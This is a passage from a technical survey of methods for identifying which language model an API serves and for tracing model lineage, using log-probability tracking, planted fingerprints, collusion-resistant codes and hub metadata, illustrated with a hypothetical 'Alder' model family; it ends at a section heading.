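Zhu and colleagues simulated providers that diverted anywhere from none to all of their requests to another model, and averaged the rank test's detection rate over that range. On everyday prompts, the averages were 0.39, 0.59 and 0.64 for 4-bit copies of three models, but only 0.05, 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit copies. Model Equality Testing did little better on the 8-bit copies. The rank test also detected LoRA fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through them.

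### Log-probability tracking

If a service returns token probabilities, the investigator can use much shorter answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a service the single letter "x" and request one token in reply. The service returns that token and the log probabilities of the most likely candidates, usually five to 20. On each of two occasions, the investigator sends the request $N$ times and averages each candidate token's log probability. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the investigator uses the lowest log probability on that list instead.

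The test statistic is the average absolute change over the $n$ tokens seen on either occasion:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token $i$. Suppose an investigator sends three requests to the retailer's chatbot on Monday and three on Friday, and the service returns two candidate tokens each time:

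| Request | Log probability of "Hello" | Log probability of "Hi" |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 | −0.48 | −1.02 |
| Monday 2 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Monday 3 | −0.52 | −0.98 |
| Friday 1 | −0.58 | −0.92 |
| Friday 2 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Friday 3 | −0.62 | −0.88 |

The average for "Hello" falls from −0.50 to −0.60, and the average for "Hi" rises from −1.00 to −0.90. Both change by 0.10, so $S = 0.10$.

A permutation test shows whether a change of that size could be noise. It pools the six replies, splits them into two groups of three in other ways, and recomputes $S$ each time. If $m$ of $B$ random splits give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

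$$\hat{p} = \frac{m}{B}$$

Six replies can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the investigator can try them all. Only the real split and the same split with the groups swapped reach a test statistic of 0.10 (no other exceeds 0.06), so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

Monday's and Friday's values don't overlap, but three replies per day are too few for the result to be significant at the 5% level. With four per day, the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, and with ten it is about 0.00001.

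### TinyChange

Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark to find out how small a change each method can detect. They made 58 variants of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. Some variants had between 1 and 512 steps of full or LoRA fine-tuning, with one training example per step. For others, the researchers deleted some weights or added random noise. Each test used ten samples per prompt from the original and ten from a variant.

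| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly testing for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Short knowledge test (100 algebra questions) | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices. The 95% confidence intervals for log-probability tracking and the knowledge test overlap, so the difference in cost is clearer than the difference in accuracy. Log-probability tracking was the most sensitive to small changes and could reliably detect a single step of full fine-tuning or the deletion of about one weight in a thousand.

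All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA fine-tuning. In the smallest Qwen model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one step of full fine-tuning, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one full step. Chauvin and colleagues explain that a LoRA update can move the weights in far fewer directions, so it captures only part of the full update.

Published adapters are probably easier to detect. TinyChange used a learning rate (which controls the size of each training step) of 0.000001, whereas the LoRA fine-tunes that the rank test detected used 0.0001. All the comparisons were between an original and its variant, so the 0.915 doesn't show how well the method separates two variants of the same original.

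Chauvin and colleagues compare services over time, but an investigator could compute $S$ against each sibling and look for the smallest value. The siblings would have to run on the same software as the service, since the method can also detect software differences.

Many services don't return log probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get similar accuracy on TinyChange from generated tokens alone. They set the temperature as low as possible and look for "border inputs", prompts for which the two most likely next tokens are almost tied. To find them, they send many random inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. Even a tiny change to the model can break a tie, after which the model gives the same answer every time. LLMPrint also looks for near-ties but selects ones that persist through fine-tuning,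 so it recognises a model's family rather than changes to the model.

### Monitoring live services

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. To avoid false alarms, they reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, for which customers might expect the weights to stay fixed.

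None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed a change. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new software. In one case, the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

The method also depends on what providers choose to return. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, 164 of 710 reachable endpoints (23%) returned log probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began refusing OpenRouter requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models but still accepted such requests through its own service.

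An incident investigator can use such records only if someone started monitoring before the incident.

### Naming the substitute

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, try to identify what is being run by relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. They repeatedly ask for simple choices, such as a random number or colour, because models favour different answers. They send 250 requests spread over five questions, compute a p-value for each question and combine these into one. They report high detection rates across 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, at a cost of less than five cents per audit for the models they priced.

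If the relay fails, the method calculates how probable the chatbot's answers are under each registered model and selects the best fit. Suppose Alder-Service gives 7 as its random digit 60% of the time and Alder-Code gives it 40% of the time. If the chatbot gives 7 in 30 of 50 replies, the likelihood ratio is $1.5^{30}/1.5^{20} = 1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1 in favour of Alder-Service. The examiner needs only a record of how often each sibling gives each answer, not token probabilities.

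The same calculation can estimate what share of requests a relay diverts to another model, a practice that *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. Miao and colleagues found that attribution was accurate in simulations based on stored answers. But the 16 models came from ten families, so most pairs of models were not closely related.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited "shadow" services, which resell proprietary models without documenting where the answers come from. It found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers, and tested eight models on each of three services, for 24 endpoints in all. LLMmap, the classifier described in the last section, matched 11 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but were unusually far from it. Model Equality Testing rejected equality with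 the official services in 40 of 66 comparisons.

In a check on six endpoints whose models were known, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of cases where the endpoint ran the model it named, and missed 5% of cases where it ran a substitute. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. These error rates come from only three substitutions, one for each model family.

The audit is good evidence that many of these endpoints differ from the official ones, but weaker evidence about what they run. LLMmap matched two endpoints sold as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. But on a hard mathematics contest, both endpoints scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, which is implausibly good for a nine-billion-weight model. Both were also much farther from GLM-4-9B's fingerprint than the official GPT-5 was from its own. I think it more likely that the real model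 was missing from LLMmap's list and LLMmap matched the endpoints to the nearest one on it.

A service can also match a model's fingerprint and still give much worse answers. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash on all three services matched the right fingerprint, but their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% for the official version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off.

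Coding agents provide another kind of evidence, because an investigator can see what they do as well as what they write. An agent works through a harness, the software that lets a model read and edit files and run tests. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models from eight families on small programming tasks in three harnesses. In one task, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and the researchers record whether the agent retries, looks for the cause or changes the code. In another, an existing test contradicts the instructions. Each fingerprint combines 272 measurements from six runs.

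When every model was on the list, the method identified the right one 91% to 99% of the time, depending on the harness. The researchers also adapted Model Equality Testing to pick the reference with the smallest gap, and it was right 67% to 81% of the time, while random guessing would be right about 4% of the time. Picking the nearest reference can therefore identify a model, but unlike testing each candidate in turn, it can't indicate that none of them match.

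Wang and colleagues then removed some models from the list but kept others from the same families. The method wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of runs from unlisted models, and it accepted and correctly named 71% to 76% of runs from listed ones. Balanced accuracy was about 80%. This test is closer to the sibling problem than a test across families, but successive releases from one company don't necessarily share base weights.

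### Differences that don't come from the weights

Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch can change the order of the arithmetic, so the log probabilities for an identical prompt vary from one request to the next. The permutation test can allow for this noise if it affects both samples equally, but a reference copy on an idle machine may not have the same noise as a busy service.

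Hardware differences seem to matter less for tests based on generated text. When Zhu and colleagues ran the same three models on two types of Nvidia chip, the rank test rejected 6% to 9% of trials, near the expected 5%. Formatting can matter much more. Model Equality Testing flagged one Mistral endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. Restoring the space lowered the rejection rate to 21%.

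Quantization can also make the right sibling fail the test, so the references should include quantized copies of each sibling, much as Gao and colleagues tested against two levels of precision.

Miao and colleagues found that changing the system prompt or other settings could also make an endpoint fail a test even with the same model behind it, though the effect varied by model. Infrastructure bugs can do the same. Bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

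A test that tolerates changes in settings may also miss small differences between siblings. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), a test based on token likelihoods rejected an honest service in every session when only the temperature had changed. A test based on a text classifier rejected at most 14% of honest sessions after changes to the temperature, the system prompt or the precision of the weights. The classifier is the better choice for distinguishing very different models, but two lightly tuned siblings may differ by less than the changes it tolerates.

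A substitute model can be harder to detect in a long conversation because it tends to copy the style of the earlier replies. Tian had one model write the first four replies and a substitute write the fifth. The classifier's detection rate fell from 87% to 54% when Claude Haiku replaced Claude Sonnet, and from 97% to 72% when DeepSeek replaced Sonnet.

Conversation history also changes the genuine model's answers. Asked for a random digit in a new conversation, Gemma gave 3 in 94% of replies, but after a long conversation it gave 7 in 77%. When the references came from new conversations, Model Equality Testing rejected the genuine model in 55% to 100% of trials for all nine models that Tian tested.

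Tian sends the same conversation to the genuine model and ranks the service's reply among the genuine ones. One turn with four reference replies provides little evidence, because an honest service's reply ranks last one time in five. Over four turns, the test detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest sessions. The four-turn test needs 16 reference replies, so testing ten siblings this way would take 160. The reference replies also have to be recent, since 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions failed when Tian collected them two to four days late.

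A provider can also tune a model to imitate another model's fingerprint, as *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* notes, citing work by Zhang, Li and Wang. So a match is weaker evidence when the provider has a reason to hide which model it runs.

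## Identifiers planted in each copy

A developer who expects to need to identify siblings later can plant a different mark in each one before releasing it. Two siblings that differ by only 0.001 nats per token take about 10,800 tokens of ordinary text to tell apart, but ten short queries can be enough if the developer has trained each one to give its own fixed answers to secret questions.

### When the developer adds the mark

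A fine-tune usually inherits any mark in its parent's weights. Suppose Alder's maker plants mark A in Alder, the retailer plants mark S in Alder-Service, and the software firm plants mark C in Alder-Code.

| Model | Marks it should contain |
|---|---|
| Alder | A |
| Alder-Service | A and S |
| Alder-Code | A and C |
| Alder-Code 2 | A and C |
| Alder-Merge | A, with weakened S and C |

Mark A shows only that a model belongs to the family. Mark C separates the two code models from Alder-Service but not from each other, because the firm planted it before training Alder-Code 2. If the firm added another mark to Alder-Code 2, a suspect model without that mark could be either Alder-Code or a copy of Alder-Code 2 that had lost the mark. The firm would do better to keep an unmarked master copy for further training and mark each release separately.

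Inherited marks also show which model descends from which. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026) describes a dispute in which one developer made the original model, a second fine-tuned it, and both find their marks in a third party's model. The first developer can settle the dispute by finding its own mark in the second developer's model.

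*FedTracker* (Shao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) marks models trained by federated learning, in which several organisations, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data. A central server plants one mark in the shared model, copies the model for each client, and then writes a different code into each copy. The shared mark shows that a leaked model came from the group, and the code shows whose copy it was.

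### Secret questions and answers

In Chain & Hash, the method that Russinovich and colleagues propose, the mark is a set of secret questions with fixed answers:

1. The developer writes ten questions, which can be strings of random tokens or unusual questions in ordinary language, and a list of 256 possible answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt".
2. For each question, the developer computes a hash of that question together with the full lists of questions and answers. The last byte of the hash, a number from 0 to 255, selects the answer.
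3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs, using many different system prompts and adding random tokens around the questions. The training also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, so that its other behaviour changes little.
4. To test a suspect model later, the developer asks the ten questions and declares a match if at least two answers are right.

Unmarked models gave the expected answer less than once in 1,000 tries. At that rate, an unmarked model would pass the test by chance about 4.5 times in 100,000. A marked model that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would pass more than 99.99% of the time.

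The hash stops a claimant from choosing whatever answers a rival's model already gives. But the claimant can still try many sets of questions, and at the rate above, about one set in 22,000 would pass by luck. A match is therefore much more convincing if the claimant can prove it chose the questions before the model's release, or if far more than two answers are right.

The false positive rate also assumes that the wrong candidates are unmarked. A marked sibling has learned to respond to other strange questions with answers from the same list, so it might respond to these questions that way too. If it always did, each answer would have a 1 in 256 chance of being right, and the sibling would pass about once in 1,500 tests. With many siblings, the developer should compare the number of right answers for each sibling's questions instead of stopping at the first set that passes.

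Chain & Hash also works on LoRA adapters. Russinovich and colleagues trained adapters on medical conversations for three models from the Llama and Phi families, then planted pairs in the adapters. Verifying an adapter took at most two queries, and the loss on the medical data rose by less than 2%. The method suits siblings well because each adapter can have its own mark while the shared base stays unchanged.

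### Thousands of pairs in one model

Ten pairs may not last long, because once a developer reveals a pair in a dispute, other people can block that question. A developer who sends copies to many recipients also needs many different sets of pairs. But training a model to give thousands of arbitrary answers damages its general ability. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance fell sharply after 256 pairs when the questions were ordinary English and the answers were random.

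One method is to plant answers that are unusual but still sensible. The developer gives the model the start of a sentence and ranks the possible next tokens by probability. The developer then sets aside the most likely tokens, which together account for 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. For example, after "Proteins are the building blocks of life, and they play a vital role", the obvious next word is "in", but the planted continuation is "as enzymes in the body".

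Such answers require only small changes to the model, so the researchers could plant 24,576 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B without a significant drop in its benchmark scores. Suppose an investigator tests $M$ pairs and requires $m$ matches, and the developer chose each answer at random from $k$ tokens. The false positive rate is then at most

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

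With $k=3$, requiring 60 matches out of 100 keeps the false-positive rate below one in a million. This bound depends only on the developer's secret random choices, so it also holds for siblings that were not trained on the same pairs.

### Codes in the weights

FedTracker writes its code into numbers that scale the signals between layers. Let $W$ be the list of these numbers, $A_i$ a secret random matrix for client $i$, and $F_i$ the client's code, a string of 128 values that are each $+1$ or $-1$. The server adjusts $W$ slightly until

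$$\operatorname{sgn}(A_i W) = F_i$$

where $\operatorname{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each entry. To trace a leaked copy, the server computes how well its weights fit each client's matrix and code, and names the client with the best fit. With 10 to 50 clients, it named the right one every time. These were small image classifiers, though, and the method needs the leaked weights. It also always names someone, so the group has to check for the shared mark first.

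*Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (Fei, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to identify a copy of an image model using only a picture it generated. A small module in the model's decoder contains the recipient's 48-bit code and adds a faint pattern to every image. A separate network recovers the code from the image, with about 99.5% of the bits correct. The developer can make a new copy by changing the module's numbers, without further training.

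Fei and colleagues require at least 41 of the 48 bits to match, and they identified the right copy among 10,000 almost every time. If an unrelated image produced random bits, it would match a given code about three times in ten million, and at least one of 10,000 codes about 0.3% of the time. LineagePrint, which relies on natural fingerprints, had trouble even telling listed fine-tunes from unlisted siblings. But a fine-tune that comes with a different decoder, as Openjourney did, would not carry the planted code.

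### When recipients combine their copies

When each recipient's copy has a different mark, two recipients can compare their copies, find the differences and change them to hide who they are. Boneh and Shaw studied this problem, called collusion, for software, documents, music and video in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*.

Fingerprinting codes deal with collusion by arranging which recipients share which digits. They rely on the Marking Assumption, which *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* (Peikert, shelat and Smith) defines. Under this assumption, colluders can't change a digit that is the same in all their copies, because comparing the copies doesn't reveal it. Where their copies differ, they can set the digit to 0 or 1, or erase it.

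Suppose Alder's maker gives marked copies to a bank, a hospital and a school, using a small version of Boneh and Shaw's code:

| Recipient | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | 111 | 111 |
| Hospital | 000 | 111 |
| School | 000 | 000 |

The maker shuffles the six positions into a secret order that is the same for every copy. When a leaked copy turns up, the maker undoes the shuffle, reads any erased digit as 0 and applies three rules. If the first block contains a 1, the bank took part, because nobody else had a 1 there. If the second block contains a 0, the school took part. If the code is exactly 000 111, the maker accuses the hospital.

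The bank's and the hospital's copies have the same second block, so if the two collude, they can change only the first. Leaving a 1 there exposes the bank, and writing all 0s produces the hospital's code. The hospital and the school face the same problem in the second block.

The bank's and the school's codes differ in all six positions, so together they can write any code. They could escape only by producing the hospital's code, which would frame the hospital. The shuffle hides which three positions belong to which block, and there are 20 ways to choose three positions out of six, so their chance of framing the hospital is at most 1 in 20. With ten positions in each block instead of three, that limit falls to 1 in 184,756.

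The code identifies at least one colluder, but not necessarily all of them. Peikert and colleagues prove that its length must grow at least with the square of the number of colluders it must guard against. Tardos codes, a later design, achieve that rate, and according to *ZK-Trace* (2026), their length grows only with the logarithm of the number of recipients.

### Collusion between models

A developer can put such a code into a model's behaviour by training every copy on the same secret questions but with different answers. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2024), in *Exploring Federated Learning Dynamics for Black-and-White-Box DNN Traitor Tracing*, do this with Tardos codes in a small image classifier. Under the Marking Assumption, a model merged from colluders' copies must give an answer that at least one of those copies would give. This was not always true in their earlier experiments,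 but the questions that still worked were enough to trace a colluder. They use a second code, in the weights, to identify the other colluders.

Nasery and colleagues decide at random whether each copy receives each pair. In one experiment with 2,048 copies, each copy had a 24.3% chance of receiving any given pair, so with 2,048 pairs in total, a copy contains about 500. Three colluders can run their copies side by side and refuse to answer whenever the copies disagree, but all three copies will still share about 29 pairs. An innocent recipient's copy contains about seven of those 29 on average. With more than 2,048 pairs, the researchers identified a colluder almost every time.

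The proof assumes that colluders give the shared answer whenever their copies agree, and the number of pairs it requires rises steeply with the size of the group. Nasery and colleagues argue that large groups are unlikely because running several models for every query is expensive. That argument doesn't cover colluders who average their copies into a single model, which costs no more to run than one copy.

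Fei and colleagues tested averaging on image models. Two random codes agree on about half their bits, and averaging preserves those bits. The rest become roughly random, so an averaged model should match each colluder's code on about 75% of bits. The measured match rates were close to that for most methods. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the detection rate fell to between 41% and 53%, while the images stayed as good as before.

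In their countermeasure, the developer reorders, rescales and flips the signs of the module's numbers differently in each copy, without changing the copy's output. Averaging the copies then mixes numbers that no longer correspond, and the averaged model produces badly degraded images. This deters collusion but doesn't identify the colluders. It would presumably also spoil an honest merge of two recipients' decoders.

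### How well marks survive

Most later changes to a model are ordinary fine-tuning or merging, not attempts to hide anything. The developers of these methods report the following results:

| Mark | Later change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 77% of pairs survived |
| 8,192 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B | The same fine-tuning | Over 60% survived |
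| 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B | Equal merge with the unmarked instruction-tuned version | 61% survived |
| 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B | Merge with only 20% from the marked model | About 10% survived |
| Chain & Hash in Llama 3 8B Instruct | Three passes through a medical dataset | Verified within 25 queries |
| FedTracker code | 30 passes of further training | Fit almost unchanged |
| 48-bit image code | 10,000 steps of fine-tuning | Over 90% of bits correct |

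If an equal merge of two marked siblings behaves like the one in the table, Alder-Merge would keep more than half of each parent's pairs, and finding pairs from both parents would distinguish it from either one. At a 20% share, about 100 of 1,024 pairs still work, which is too few for the formula above because it allows for up to a third matching by chance. Unmarked models rarely give the planted answers, so 100 matches would still be suspicious, but the investigator would need to measure the chance rate on real siblings to interpret them.

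Independent confirmation is scarce because most comparisons come from researchers proposing a rival method. *CTCC* (2025) found that marks fade as the marked model's share of a merge falls, and that one older method survived some ways of merging but not others. *EverTracer* (2025) reports that competing marks did much worse than its own in most tests of fine-tuning and merging. Developers should therefore test a mark against the kinds of training and merging their users are likely to do.

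A system prompt can hide a mark without changing any weights. Russinovich and colleagues told a model marked with Nasery and colleagues' method to talk like a pirate, and the share of planted answers it gave fell from 100% to below 10%. Another setting of the method raised that share to about 90%, but the model then followed system prompts less reliably. None of these methods guarantees that a mark will survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

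### What planted marks cannot do

Everyone who downloads a public model gets the same file and therefore the same mark. To find out which recipient leaked a model, the developer has to give each recipient a copy with its own mark, which is practical for licensed customers but not for an open release on Hugging Face.

Secret pairs also can't show which model wrote an existing text. They identify the model that is answering now, so if the retailer replaced Alder-Service after an incident, the test would identify the replacement. A code that appears in every output, like the one in Fei and colleagues' images, doesn't have this problem. Secret pairs are also unlikely to reveal distillation, because a student model trained on another model's ordinary answers would not have been trained on the secret questions.

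It is too late to plant marks in models already released without them. If Alder's maker publishes a marked version now, the mark will identify only descendants of that version, and anyone can keep fine-tuning the old file. The retailer can still mark its next fine-tune of the unmarked Alder, but that won't help an investigator tell apart the siblings already in use, or any that a hobbyist makes without a mark. For those, the investigator has to rely on natural fingerprints or on records such as file hashes and server logs.

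## Family trees and records on model hubs

An investigator who finds no planted mark can turn to the hub's records. If Alder-Code 2 is on Hugging Face, its page may link to Alder-Code as its parent, and Alder-Code's page may link to Alder. The investigator can follow these links up and back down to list siblings and cousins within minutes. But the links depend on what uploaders chose to enter, so researchers have also developed ways to reconstruct the family tree from the models themselves.

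### What the hub records

Ritch counted 3,265,679 models on Hugging Face on 23 November 2026, of which 441,895 were tagged for text generation. The snapshot in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, by Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), has about 101,000 models created in 2022 and 1.15 million created in 2025.

An uploader can name a model's parent in its record, but this field is optional, and Ogawa and colleagues point out that no mechanism checks it. An entry can be wrong without dishonesty, for example because someone made a mistake or re-uploaded someone else's model.

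The most direct measurement of how often parentage is unrecorded comes from *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), which examined 2024 records of more than 800,000 models. At least 36% had no model card. The researchers used Llama 3 to read the remaining cards and found that about 35% of those contained nothing useful about the model's origins. Overall, about 60% of the models had no useful parentage information.

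The other 330,000 cards often listed only the base model at the top of the family. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of these 330,000 listed the actual parent. So at most about one model in five had a documented parent.

The hub is now about four times as large, and newer measurements mostly cover other metadata fields. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues studied 317,133 language models in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026). More than half of the entries for licence and for reuse method (such as fine-tuning, quantization or merging) were empty. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman looked only at the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. Even among those, 27% had no licence entry and 61% listed no dataset. These results don't measure how often parent models are missing, so the 60% figure may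 have risen or fallen since 2024.

Software can fill some of the gaps. Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict missing entries from a model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of chains with a traceable reuse method from 31,795 to 131,788. But the added entries are predictions, and they identify the reuse method, not the parent model.

When a model has a card, reading it is a good way to identify the model's base. Podstawski (2026), in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark*, checked a benchmark built from a December 2024 crawl of Hugging Face. One of its tests is to identify the base of a derived model. Reading the model's card did almost as well as the best published method, which learns from a graph of links between models. The test's answers came from the hub's own data, though, so this result doesn't apply to undocumented models.

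### Building a tree from the weights

Horwitz and colleagues' method, MoTHer, uses weight files to work out which models to link and which of each linked pair came first.

For fully fine-tuned models, one method averages the distance between two models' weights across layers. In a tree of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of links between two models. Siblings are two links apart, so they should be farther from each other than from their parent.

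This usually works because siblings tend to be farther from each other than from their base. If Alder-Service and Alder-Code are each one unit from Alder in perpendicular directions, they are about 1.41 units apart. When both are equally far from Alder, they are closer to each other than to Alder only if the cosine between their weight differences from Alder exceeds 0.5. Li and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.023 between real siblings, so this should be rare.

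Horwitz and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier three times with the same recipe, changing only the random seed, and every pair of siblings was still farther apart than either was from the parent. The test was small, but it suggests that comparing weights can distinguish models with the same training data and style.

For LoRA models, MoTHer uses the rank of the weight difference instead. If Alder-Service and Alder-Code each come from a rank-16 adapter, each differs from Alder by a matrix of rank at most 16 per layer. The difference between the two can have rank up to 32.

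Distance is the same in both directions, so MoTHer uses the shape of the weight distribution to find the parent. It calculates the kurtosis, which is larger when a distribution has more extreme values, and adds it up over the layers:

$$k(u) = \sum_{l} \frac{E\left[(u_l-\mu_l)^4\right]}{\left(E\left[(u_l-\mu_l)^2\right]\right)^2}$$

Here $u_l$ is the weights in layer $l$ and $\mu_l$ is their mean. Kurtosis tended to rise while a model trained on broad data and to fall while it specialised, so the parent in a pair of linked fine-tunes is probably the one with higher kurtosis. The user has to specify which kind of training took place when using MoTHer, because the wrong choice reverses this rule.

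An algorithm then finds the directed tree with the lowest total distance, including a penalty for each link whose direction conflicts with the kurtosis. On sets of 105 image classifiers in five families, MoTHer found both the right link and the right direction 100% of the time for LoRA models with varied ranks, 96% for LoRA models of equal rank, and 94% for full fine-tunes. In a deeper tree of 121 models, the figure was 79%.

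Horwitz and colleagues also tested MoTHer on five versions of Stable Diffusion whose model cards describe their history. It got one link wrong, identifying version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3 when the two are siblings. The weight distance caused the error, which could happen if both versions had moved in similar directions from their parent.

### Building a tree from token probabilities

If a service returns token probabilities but keeps the weights private, an investigator can use Ogawa and colleagues' method, TRACE. Fine-tuning makes a model's training examples more probable, and a child inherits most of that increase from its parent. TRACE looks for the model that differs from the suspected child by exactly one round of training.

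For each fine-tuning task $\tau$, the investigator collects example prompts with their answers. Let $L_m(\tau)$ be the log probability per token that model $m$ gives to an answer, averaged over all the examples. The change from model $f$ to model $m$ is

$$\delta_\tau(f\to m) = L_m(\tau) - L_f(\tau)$$

One version of the method, TRACE-Edge, turns these changes into a score for the claim that $f$ is the parent of $m$:

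$$s(f\to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\bigl(\delta_{(2)},\,|\delta_{\min}|\bigr)$$

where $\delta_{(1)}$ is the largest change, $\delta_{(2)}$ the second largest and $\delta_{\min}$ the lowest. The score is high when the model improved on one task and changed little on the others.

Suppose the software firm also trains Alder-Code on software manuals to make Alder-Docs, a sibling of Alder-Code 2. The four models give these average log probabilities:

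| Model | Older code | Newer code | Manuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Alder-Code | −1.4 | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Alder-Code 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Alder-Docs | −1.4 | −2.1 | −1.5 |

To find the parent of Alder-Code 2, the investigator subtracts each candidate's row from Alder-Code 2's row:

| Candidate | Change on older code | Change on newer code | Change on manuals | Score |
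|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Code (parent) | −0.1 | +0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Alder (grandparent) | +0.5 | +0.7 | 0.0 | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Alder-Docs (sibling) | −0.1 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.0 |

Alder scores lower than Alder-Code because two rounds of training separate it from Alder-Code 2. Alder-Docs scores lowest because Alder-Code 2 is much worse than Alder-Docs on manuals, and a child of Alder-Docs should have inherited that skill. The reverse of the first comparison, which tests whether Alder-Code came from Alder-Code 2, scores −0.5. TRACE-Edge scores every ordered pair and picks the tree with the highest total.

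TRACE-Set, the other version, lists the tasks on which each model clearly beats the base. It then looks for a parent whose list is the same but one task shorter.

Ogawa and colleagues tested both on 25 trees, made by building five kinds of tree with five random seeds each. Every tree had seven or nine models, descended from a Llama or Qwen base through LoRA fine-tuning. The table gives the share of models for which each method found the right parent when it knew the base:

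| Method | Probed with the training examples | Probed with held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| Treating every model as a child of the base | 32% | 32% |
| Linking models whose outputs agree most | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | 74% | 56% |

With held-out examples, which came from the same datasets but were not used to train the models, TRACE-Edge did only slightly better than a method that needs no token probabilities, and its results varied widely between trees. On the trees built from Llama 3.1 8B, it found 23% of parents, fewer than it would have found by treating every model as a child of the base.

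The inherited part of the signal weakens most with held-out examples. When the researchers compared models with the base, tasks from earlier generations showed the expected positive change in 92% of cases with training examples but only 46% with held-out ones. TRACE is therefore most useful to someone who has the training data, such as a customer who supplied it to a vendor.

Weights were far more reliable. Building the trees from weight distances recovered every link, but not which of the two linked models was the parent. Since links in a tree lead away from the base, knowing the base would be enough to identify every parent.

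Siblings in these experiments always trained on different tasks. If the firm had trained a twin of Alder-Code on the same examples with a different seed, the twin's row in the first table would be almost identical to Alder-Code's. TRACE would then have little basis for identifying which of the two was the parent of Alder-Code 2.

### Building a tree from outputs

PhyloLM needs only generated text. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, adapted it from genetics, with prompts in place of genes and completions in place of gene variants. They ask each model to complete 128 prompts 32 times each and compare the first four characters of the completions. If $p_A(a\mid g)$ is the share of model A's completions of prompt $g$ that begin with $a$, the similarity of two models is

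$$S(A,B) = \frac{\sum_{g,a} p_A(a\mid g)\,p_B(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_{g,a} p_A(a\mid g)^2\;\sum_{g,a} p_B(a\mid g)^2}}$$

The similarity $S$ is 1 when the two models produce the same completions equally often and 0 when they have no completions in common. The distance between them is $-\log S$. Neighbour joining, a standard algorithm from genetics, turns the distances into a tree.

Yax and colleagues applied PhyloLM to 111 open and 45 closed models, and the resulting trees mostly grouped them by family. In a test with maths prompts on five descendants of Mistral 7B, the branches matched the documented history. With code prompts, the branches were still right, but the algorithm put the root in the wrong place.

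The algorithm puts every species at the tip of a branch because in biology the common ancestor is usually extinct. On a model hub the ancestor is often still available, but PhyloLM would put Alder at a tip beside Alder-Service and Alder-Code, as if it were another sibling. Similar training data can also make unrelated models appear close together in the tree. OPT, Pythia and a small Falcon model did, and all three had been trained on versions of the same web collection.

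### Whether a sibling can pass as a parent

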